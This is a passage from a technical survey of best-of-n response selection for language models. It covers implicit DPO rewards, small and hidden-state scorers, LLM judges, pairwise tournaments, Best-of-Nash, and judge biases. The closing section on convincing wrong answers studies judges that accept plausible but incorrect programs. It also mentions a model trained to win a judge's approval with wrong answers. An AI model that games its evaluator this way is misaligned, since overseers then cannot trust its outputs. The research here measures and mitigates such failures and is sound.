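Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, do without the tuned model. They put a few demonstrations d, each a prompt with a good answer, in front of the user's prompt, and let the model in this state play the part of π*. The method draws n candidates from the model with the demonstrations in place and returns the one with the highest

$$S(d,x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid d,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

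Only one model has to be in memory. As a justification, Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which reading examples has roughly the same effect on a model's attention layers as a small change to their weights. That result is an approximation, and it doesn't show that the change is the one that would maximise a preference reward. It is safer to take S at face value, as a measure of how much likelier the demonstrations make a response. A candidate scores well if it resembles the good examples in ways that the bare prompt would not have brought about. (The formula for π(y|x) printed in the paper adds up the token probabilities where the derivation calls for their product, so the score in the experiments may differ somewhat from this one.)

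The experiments used two demonstrations, three candidates and three seven-billion-parameter models without chat training. The prompts came from hh-rlhf. LLaMA-2-7B-chat generated the answers in the demonstrations, and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The scores have no natural unit; for comparison, LLaMA-2-7B-chat averaged 83.6.

| Generator | No demonstrations | Demonstrations, random choice of three | Demonstrations, best of three by S |
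|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | −36.5 | 18.1 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | −30.7 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −11.8 | 63.7 | 68.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the demonstrations, which add 55 to 88 points before any selection. Choosing by S adds another 5 to 7 points, which is respectable for three candidates. Song and colleagues also compare ICDPO with a form of best-of-n that uses LLaMA-2-7B-chat's probabilities as the score, and this baseline's results stay close to those in the first column. But its candidates apparently came from the models without demonstrations, so the comparison is weak evidence about which score is better.

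A refined version replaces the denominator with the probability the model assigns when given bad answers as examples, so the score contrasts good examples with bad ones. This added one to three points. Retrieving demonstrations that resemble the user's prompt raised LLaMA 7B's score much further, to 51.6, though retrieval improves the candidates as well as the scoring.

Song and colleagues tested how well S ranks candidates by comparing its rankings with GPT-4's on three candidates for each of 200 prompts. In most cases the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model agreed best with GPT-4, LLaMA-2-7B-chat's probabilities came second, and S was a close third. The numerator of S alone agreed much less with GPT-4, which supports dividing by the untuned model's probability.

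They also used the ordinary implicit reward to select among candidates from models they had tuned with DPO. This raised the average grade in all six combinations of model and training data, by 0.6 to 9.3 points. Selecting by the ratio can therefore still help after tuning, because a tuned model's responses also vary in quality.

### A small pair guiding a larger model

The two models in the ratio can be much smaller than the generator. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) computes the ratio from a small tuned model and its untuned version, and samples text from a large frozen model. The denominator therefore comes from a different model than the candidates do. Scoring requires only the text of a response, which the small models tokenise themselves, so the method works with a generator that has a different vocabulary or is available only through a paid API.

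Zhou and colleagues also use the ratio to score unfinished responses. An ordinary reward model learns from complete responses, and its score for half a response may mean little. For the implicit reward there is an exact interpretation. The probability that π* begins its response with y′ is the sum of its probabilities for every response that starts that way. Inserting the formula for π* gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,\,y'z)/\beta}\right]-\beta\log Z(x),$$

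where z is a continuation that the untuned model might write after y′. The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over these continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. A beginning with a high ratio is therefore one from which good complete responses are likely. The weak point is that the average runs over the small model's continuations, and the large model may carry on quite differently.

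The search works on W unfinished responses at a time:

1. For each of them, draw K continuations of L tokens from the large model.
2. Score the resulting W × K beginnings with the small pair's log-ratio.
3. Keep the W highest and discard the others.
4. Repeat until all are complete, and return the one with the highest score.

If W is 1 and L is long enough for a whole response, this is best-of-n with n = K. Shorter chunks allow the search to abandon a bad response early, but the response is then judged on less text. Zhou and colleagues found that short chunks worked best for steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, and chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries.

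*TreeBoN* (Qiu et al., 2024) applies the same idea to a tree of partial responses. It scores them with token-level log-ratios from a DPO-tuned model, prunes low-scoring branches and extends the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested their search on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. One guiding pair was Zephyr 7B β and its untuned version, Mistral 7B SFT β, which is also the generator in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed. The other was the DPO-tuned Tulu 2 7B and its untuned version. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent. The search always handled as many continuations at once (W × K) as best-of-n had candidates.

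| Generator | n | Alone | Best-of-n, Zephyr pair | Search, Zephyr pair | Best-of-n, Tulu pair | Search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 16 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 4 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

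In the best-known of these 2024 results, the Zephyr pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%. Zephyr's own win rate is only 13.2%, so a model can help select better responses than it could write.

Zhou and colleagues describe the gains from best-of-n as limited, if there are any, but their own results are better than that suggests. On average, best-of-n achieved about two thirds of the search's gain with the Zephyr pair, but only about a third with the Tulu pair. The case for best-of-n is weakest with the largest generator. Two reward models also graded the responses, and both scored the best of four from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, chosen by the Zephyr pair, hardly higher than a single response. The search improved both scores slightly. With 805 prompts, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but the search beat the unguided model in all ten comparisons.

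Zhou and colleagues ask whether a weak pair can help with tasks that have a correct answer, and the question is still open. A seven-billion-parameter model may well recognise a clear and polite reply from a model ten times its size, but it is less likely to notice an error in a proof that it couldn't have written.

### The implicit reward beside explicit reward models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark, tests more directly whether scorers respond to what a particular user wants. It has 1,097 items, each with four responses to the same question in very different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that only this response suits, and then two paraphrases of that prompt. The scorer has to give the response that fits the prompt the highest score of the four. In one item, the question is what armed robbery means. A terse legal definition suits a user preparing court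 documents, and a chatty explanation suits someone running a safety workshop for teenagers.

| Scorer | Fitting response ranked first of four (%) | Fitting response preferred in a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr 7B β, implicit reward | 29.9 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO, implicit reward | 31.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, log-probability | 37.2 | 61.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 39.3 | 62.7 |
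| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 70.0 |

The two Tulu scorers share a base model, so the eight-point gap between them is the fairest measure of how much worse the implicit reward performs than an explicit one. The best explicit reward model of this size scores a further ten points higher.

Each of the four responses is the right choice for one of the four prompts, so a scorer that ignored the prompt would get exactly 25%. The implicit rewards are not far above that, possibly because of the form of the ratio. An untuned model that can already follow a request for a formal tone gives a formal response a higher probability, and dividing by this probability removes the credit for following the request, leaving only what preference tuning added. The row for Qwen2.5 fits this explanation, since it uses one model's log-probability without a denominator (and gives most weight to the opening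 tokens) and does better than either ratio. But Qwen2.5 is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the denominator.

If that is the reason, the implicit reward should do better in real best-of-n than it does on *RMGAP*. Three of the four responses in *RMGAP* are written for someone else. In best-of-n, the generator writes every candidate for the actual prompt, including any request for a formal tone or a simple explanation, so few candidates miss the style completely. The benchmark also covers only style, and language models wrote all its prompts and responses.

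A dedicated reward model can also fail here. RM-Mistral-7B, which followed the gold score more closely than any other proxy in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed, ranked the response that fit the user first 25.2% of the time, no better than chance. Either judging general quality and judging fit to a user are quite separate abilities, or something went wrong when Zhou and Li ran this model.

### Linear layers on the generator's hidden states

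A scorer can use the hidden states that the generator already computes instead of consulting other language models. A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, and the model produces one at every layer for every token. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, averaged these numbers over each solution and found that a linear classifier could use the averages to tell whether the solution was correct with about 80% accuracy. The accuracy varied little between layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

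Their scorer, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers into one long list h_t for each token t. A single linear layer turns the list into two numbers, a reward r_t and a weight g_t, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. The score of the response is the weighted average

$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

The weights matter because most words in a solution give little information about whether it is right. In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the largest contributions come from numbers, mathematical symbols, the word "answer" and the end-of-response marker. For Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as a typical reward model.

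For each task, the generator itself answers 6,000 training questions eight times each, and a program labels every answer right or wrong, so training uses no human preference data. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that are correct, averaged over three generators of three to eight billion parameters and over n = 4, 16 and 64. The last column gives results for EurusRM-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same answers used to train SWIFT.

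| Task | SWIFT | Best of six public reward models | EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, multiple choice) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Code comprehension | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

SWIFT has an advantage over the public reward models, because it trains on questions from the same dataset and on answers from the same generator. The fine-tuned model shares that advantage and still trails on all five tasks, although on GSM8K the gap is tiny. (Guo and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights when they fine-tuned it, so a full fine-tuning might do better.)

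Using four layers of Llama 3.1 8B instead of all lowered SWIFT's average on the three mathematics sets by only 0.1 points. Some closed models reveal their output scores for each token but not their hidden states. For these, a version of SWIFT trained on the scores alone averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best public reward model.

The baselines in these tables are all reward models, so they leave out plain majority voting, the least resource-intensive alternative, which needs no labels. On MATH problems, SWIFT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47.2% to 59.4% with 16 candidates. Majority voting gained slightly more with the same model and number of candidates in tests by Ontalvilla and colleagues, although the questions and settings differ. SWIFT's clearer advantage over majority voting is that it can select a correct answer that few candidates share.

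Guo and colleagues trained and tested SWIFT on correctness. Hidden states might also carry information about whether a reply is tactful or too long, but these experiments don't show it.

### Small scorers trained on preferences

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, come closer to human preference. They use the language model Gemma 2B to turn each response into a single embedding of 2,048 numbers, which they store. They then train either a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters or a set of decision trees on these embeddings. Both train in under half a minute on an ordinary processor.

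The prompts come from the Helpful and Harmless parts of hh-rlhf. Three language models wrote ten responses to each prompt, and a trusted reward model labelled between 500 and 10,000 pairs in place of people. Sun and colleagues also deliberately made between 5% and 45% of the labels wrong. For the test, they ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts.

On Harmless, the small scorers did as well as a full reward model built on Gemma 2B. On Helpful they fell behind, and the gap grew with the number and accuracy of the labels. When labels were few or mostly noise, the small scorers matched or beat the larger model, which has enough capacity to learn the label errors too. Song and colleagues found a similar split between the two kinds of prompt, and suggest that harmlessness may need only changes of style while helpfulness needs more substance. An embedding made for predicting the next word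 may capture the tone of a response better than the quality of its advice.

When the generator also supplies the embedding, the embedding is a by-product of generation and needs no extra computation, an advantage Sun and colleagues stress. But in their tests with Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as generators, the embeddings came from Gemma 2B, which had to read every response separately.

In 2024, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović proposed direct preference heads, which build the scorer into the generator. The model gets a second output layer that produces a preference score, alongside the usual one that predicts the next token. Training on preferences doesn't directly change the text the model writes. They tested the method on language-understanding and question-answering benchmarks, where the score selects an answer, so the results are better evidence of how well it picks correct answers than of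 how well it ranks chat responses by preference.

A small model can also take the text itself as input. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned encoders, language models that use the words on both sides of each position and are better suited to judging text than to writing it. The larger version has 400 million parameters. The input is an instruction, such as to choose the safer response, followed by two responses and a sentence with a missing word, which the model fills in to name the better response.

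Pan trained three specialist models, one on about 183,000 chat pairs, one on 55,000 reasoning pairs and one on 42,000 safety pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the RewardBench benchmark that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning (mathematics and code) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
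| Pan's single large model for all areas | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| OpenAssistant's encoder | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The small specialist matches a reward model 175 times its size on reasoning but trails it by eleven points on chat, the area closest to everyday preference, even though chat had the most training data. A round of training on ordinary conversations raised its chat score to 83.9%. Using the specialists also requires knowing the type of each prompt in advance, since the single model for all areas does much worse.

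The comparison favours Pan's models by an unknown amount because they take both responses as input at once, while the official test requires a separate score for each. Without separate scores, best-of-n selection requires either a knockout among the candidates, which takes 127 comparisons for 128 candidates, or a comparison of every pair, which takes 8,128. Pan doesn't report a best-of-n experiment.

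OpenAssistant's encoder, however, has been tested in best-of-n selection. It is the OASST proxy in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed, where it selected better responses than random choice and MBR decoding did on all three sets of prompts, even though it scores below chance on RewardBench's mathematics and code. For open-ended responses, this is better direct evidence for a small scorer than there is for any of the newer methods.

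### Reward models by another name

Arguably, nearly all of these methods use a reward model, even when they avoid the term. The paper that introduced DPO is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO fits the log-ratio to human comparisons with the same loss as an ordinary reward model, and Pan and Sun and colleagues call their scorers reward models.

The objection is right about the labels, since anyone who downloads the Zephyr pair still relies on the preferences used to tune it. The pair doesn't save memory either. It has about 14 billion parameters in total, more than the eight-billion-parameter reward models that beat the implicit reward on *RMGAP*. A team that can run the pair could run one of those reward models instead, and it would probably be the better choice for scoring finished responses. The pair's advantage is that it can score unfinished responses.

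The objection is weaker against the small trained scorers, and weakest against ICDPO, which uses two examples instead of thousands of comparisons. An operator who wants shorter answers can write two short examples in a few minutes. But the examples in the ICDPO experiments came from a chat model that had learned from human preferences.

### Unfamiliar responses

A trained scorer is reliable only on responses like those in its training data. For the implicit reward, training on comparisons teaches how the log-ratio should differ between chosen and rejected responses, but does not directly constrain its value on other kinds of text. The log-ratio is also a small difference between two large numbers. A long response may have a log-probability of −400 under one model and −395 under the other. An error of one or two per cent in either figure can reverse a ranking, and such errors are more likely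 when neither model has seen much text in the response's style.

Large reward models have the same weakness, as tests by Guo and colleagues show. On AQuA-RAT, a single answer from Ministral 8B is right 56.6% of the time. When EurusRM-7B selected among 4, 16 and 64 answers, accuracy fell to 48.4%, 34.6% and 27.2%. Fine-tuning the same reward model on Ministral's own answers raised these figures to 71.2%, 71.8% and 71.0%. The earlier failure therefore came from a lack of training on answers like these, not from the reward model's size.

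This favours small scorers, which take little compute to retrain for each new generator. SWIFT has to be retrained, because a scorer trained on one model's hidden states can't use another's. It may also do poorly on new kinds of question. Guo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset each time, so their results don't show how a SWIFT scorer trained on algebra would do on code.

Combining SWIFT with a large reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, but not noticeably on MATH. Each scorer ranked the candidates, and the method chose the candidate whose worse rank was the best, so that an answer only one scorer ranked highly could not win. This combination still needs the large reward model that SWIFT was meant to replace.

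## Letting a language model judge or compare the candidates

A general-purpose chat model can score candidates without the retraining that small scorers need, and an operator with a new criterion only has to edit its instructions. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. (Universal self-consistency also asks a model to choose, but by agreement among the candidates, whereas a judge assesses their quality.)

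### Grades, the probability of "yes", and comparisons

The simplest method is to show the judge the user's prompt and one response, and ask for a grade from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. This takes one call per candidate, but candidates can tie. If a judge grades sixteen candidates from 1 to 5, at least four of them must share a grade, and several often share the highest one.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, avoid most ties by asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code is correct. They ignore the word the judge would write and use the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

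$$s(x,y)=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}.$$

In their example, a correct function for the Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67 and a faulty version scores 0.35. Because the score is continuous, two candidates rarely tie. Even a small model can produce it, but the method needs access to the judge's token probabilities, which some paid services hide.

Qwen 2.5 7B chose the better response in 77.7% of RewardBench pairs using this score and in 49.8% using grades up to 5. Llama 3.2 1B did so in 71.5% and 24.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so the low figures for grades suggest that tied pairs counted as errors, although best-of-n would pick the right response in half of them. The method is also weaker on chat, where Qwen 2.5 7B got 78.3% of pairs right but the other seven models in the comparison got between 35% and 64%. Garg and colleagues used an automated search to choose a different prompt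 for each category, and they report these results for pairs, not for best-of-n selection.

In the third method, the judge compares two responses at a time and chooses the better one. The judge doesn't need a consistent scale across calls, and it can detect small differences that a grade would miss. But each call covers only two candidates, so the method needs a rule for picking a winner from many comparisons.

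### From comparisons to a winner

In a knockout tournament, the judge compares the candidates in pairs, discards the losers, and pairs the winners again until one is left. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) studies this procedure and points out that a single language model can both write the candidates and compare them. A knockout among n candidates takes only n − 1 matches, but *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes that the result depends on the seeding, meaning which candidates are paired with each other.

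Errors also add up over the rounds of a tournament, because the best of 128 candidates has to win seven matches. If the judge gets each of them right 80% of the time, independently, that candidate wins the tournament only 21% of the time. Repeating each match and taking the majority verdict helps if the errors are random, but not if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

The Borda rule compares every pair and returns the candidate with the highest average win rate. If P_ij is the probability that candidate i beats candidate j, its score is

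$$b_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}.$$

With 128 candidates, one wrong verdict changes a score by less than one percentage point, so this rule is much more robust than a knockout. But the number of comparisons grows with n² instead of n. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists other ways to summarise the pairwise verdicts, including counting each candidate's wins and losses (Copeland's rule) and fitting Bradley-Terry scores.

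Best-of-Nash, which Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, introduced, uses the same table but treats it as a game. Two players each choose a candidate, and the one whose candidate wins the comparison gets the point. The method finds the probabilities π_i with which a player should choose the candidates so that no opponent can expect to win more than half the time:

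$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i}\pi_i P_{ij}.$$

It then draws the response at random with these probabilities. If one candidate beats every other, that candidate gets all the probability, and Best-of-Nash and Borda usually agree. They can differ when no such candidate exists.

### What a single score cannot express

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and three groups of users of equal size. The first group cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second wants brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants a warm tone and ranks them C, A, B. Every user has a consistent ranking, yet two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

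No numerical score can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that users prefer the first. Each difference here would have to be log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but the three logarithms add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three candidates the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

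In this example the winner of a knockout is whichever candidate sits out the first match. Borda gives a three-way tie, and Best-of-Nash returns each candidate a third of the time. An uneven cycle shows how the last two rules differ (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate (Borda) | Probability under Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% | 1/6 |
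| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% | 1/6 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% | 2/3 |

Borda returns A, mainly because A beats B so easily. A fitted Bradley-Terry model would also put A first and wrongly predict that A beats C. Best-of-Nash returns C most of the time, and its mixture wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three candidates. This protects against an opponent who knows the method and picks the candidate most likely to beat it. A user who sees a single response faces no such opponent, so it is debatable whether this guarantee matters more than a high average win rate.

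A trained model can represent cycles without comparing every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest case each response gets two numbers, (a, b), and the log-odds that response i beats response j are a_i b_j − b_i a_j. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius one form a cycle, with each beating the next about 70% of the time. If b is the same for every response, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The model processes each response once, so the number of model calls grows with n instead of n².

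Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Because they built the cycles deliberately, these results show what each model can represent but not how often cycles occur. On RewardBench, which is not built around cycles, the best version of their model improved average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one.

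Hosseini and colleagues found that one candidate beat all the others in 73.8% of their samples of 64 candidates. In the rest, the leading candidates were tied or part of a cycle. However, a trained preference model made these comparisons, so some of the cycles may come from its errors rather than from real conflicts among people.

### Best-of-Nash against a reward model

Hosseini and colleagues tested Best-of-Nash on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without preference training wrote 64 candidates per prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each selected response with the dataset's reference answer in both presentation orders, and a response had to be preferred in both to win. The table gives win rates in per cent, counting each draw as half a win.

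| Prompts | Single sample | Borda | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (general questions) | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 45.7 | 48.8 |

Borda does almost as well as the game, so nearly all of the gain comes from pairwise selection. On the summaries, replacing the preference model with the much smaller PairRM gave similar win rates.

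Hosseini and colleagues also compared pairwise selection with an ordinary reward model. They trained two scorers from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, one that gives each response a Bradley-Terry score and one that compares two responses. With 128 candidates per prompt, a random candidate won 47.0% of comparisons with the response people had preferred, best-of-n with the Bradley-Terry score won 64.0%, and Best-of-Nash won 68.0%.

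This is a fair comparison of the two kinds of scorer, but on about 100 prompts a difference of four points could be chance, and Hosseini and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Pairwise selection also needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt, while the reward model needed 128 scores. The preference model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model, so the method avoids giving each candidate a single score but still requires training a model on human preferences. A prompted judge could make the pairwise comparisons instead, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test one.

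Hosseini and colleagues also prove that Best-of-Nash comes close to the best possible mixture over all responses. The theorem requires n to be larger than one divided by the probability of the model's rarest response. That number is enormous for all but very short texts, so the guarantee is of little use for 64 or 128 candidates.

### Why a judge that agrees with the reference can select badly

A judge's published agreement with people may not indicate how well it selects the best response. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from large Llama models, and GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 100. Reference scores that came with the data stood in for true quality.

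Selecting the response with the highest grade achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice, even though the correlation between the grades and the reference scores over all responses was 0.47, which many teams would find acceptable. It found the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation reflects both how well a judge separates hard prompts from easy ones and how well it ranks the responses to a single prompt. Some prompts get poor responses from every model and others get good responses from all of them, so a judge that can tell these prompts apart will agree with the reference scores across prompts even if it can't rank the responses to any one prompt. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Once he removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.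 Best-of-n depends only on this within-prompt correlation.

Coarse grades made matters worse. GPT-5 used only about twenty of the 101 possible grades, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. If four responses have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same grade, selection is random and the chosen response has an average true score of 0.74.

Easy test cases can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar responses. He also tested five other judges on 500 prompts:

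| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower for every judge. However, the newest judge selected far better than the others, so poor selection isn't inherent in the method, and current models may do better still.

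Comparing responses directly, instead of grading each one, reduced GPT-5's tie rate on 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raise both results. Where the grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often identify the better response even when it had given both the same grade.

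With four candidates and every pair compared, however, grades did better than comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement with grades and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5 achieved 79.8% and 68.6%. Comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. But these tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's grades did nearly four times as well here as in the main experiment, so the tests are too small to show which method is better.

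Another remedy is to grade each response five times and average the grades. In a test on 500 prompts, this reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the grading only for the two leading candidates, and only when their grades were close, achieved most of that gain with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Most of these candidates came from different models or different instructions, which is unusual for best-of-n. In Landesberg's one test with four samples from the same model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The test covered just 24 prompts, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that a high overall correlation may not lead to good selection.

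### Position bias

Judges that compare two responses often favour one position over the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen 3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

The direction and size of position bias depend on the judge. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the second position. In a knockout, the order of presentation can decide which candidate wins if the judge is strongly biased.

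The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of calls. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a description by a person and one by a model, in both orders. In the runs that recorded positions, position alone decided a median of 40% of the items. Leaving those items out changed the share of choices that favoured the model's text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42 points. The remaining verdicts may still not match what people prefer.

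Grading one response at a time doesn't completely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in the grading instructions affects the grades. Balancing the order changed which response got the highest grade in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the least biased judge. It didn't necessarily bring the grades closer to human ones.

*DIAL* (2026) describes two other ways to handle the order effect: retraining the judge, or estimating the effect statistically and subtracting it. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained has no order effect, because swapping the two responses in its formula exactly reverses the result.

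### A taste for model-written text

Walter Laurito and colleagues published the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed in 2025. It used descriptions of products, scientific papers and films to test whether language models favour text by other language models. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin tested whether each model also prefers its own writing to that of other models. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so any preference for their own writing is far smaller than the preferences the models share. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

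In best-of-n a model writes all the candidates, but a judge that prefers model-written text to human text could still favour the ones that sound most like a language model, when people might prefer a plainer one. If a second model evaluates whether selection improved the responses, it may share this preference and report a larger gain than people would.

One proposed remedy is to rewrite both responses in the same style before judging them. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study by Z.-Y. Chen, H. Wang and others in which this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The effect of rewriting on the shared taste, which is a different bias, is uncertain. Rewriting also takes an extra generation per candidate and removes differences in style that users may care about.

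### Convincing wrong answers

A judge with no correct answer to compare against can only assess whether a response looks right. Some wrong responses look right, and a larger n gives the judge more of them to choose from. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on 120 programming problems. Qwen 3 1.7B wrote and judged sixteen programs for each problem, and hidden tests checked whether the program it selected worked.

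With a single program, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. With the best of sixteen, the gap was 58.8 points. The judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed, compared with 27% without selection. Generating sixteen times as many programs therefore raised the judge's acceptance rate but barely changed the pass rate.

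Larger judges also accepted too many programs. The gap at sixteen candidates was 0.378 with Qwen 3 8B and 0.522 with Gemma 3 12B. Requiring three judges to agree helped only partly, because they tended to accept the same wrong programs. They unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as if their errors had been independent.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Zhou had several judges assess the same programs under a strict and a lenient prompt, a difference he describes as a one-word change in framing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap went from −0.106 to +0.722. This judge rejected nearly everything under the strict prompt, including 90% of the correct programs, and accepted nearly everything under the lenient one, including 92% of the wrong ones. A general shift in strictness doesn't harm best-of-n if the ranking stays the same. But a judge that gives nearly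 every candidate the same verdict provides no useful ranking under either prompt.

Despite these results, selection by a judge may keep improving as candidates are added. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used two mid-sized judges on open-ended questions and found that the gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. However, GPT-OSS-120B gave the final grades, and one of the judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, so shared preferences may account for part of the gain.

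Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write its own solution before assessing the candidate. If seeing the candidate doesn't influence that solution, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. On school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers from a model trained to get its approval when it was told to solve the problem independently. Requiring it to state its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%.

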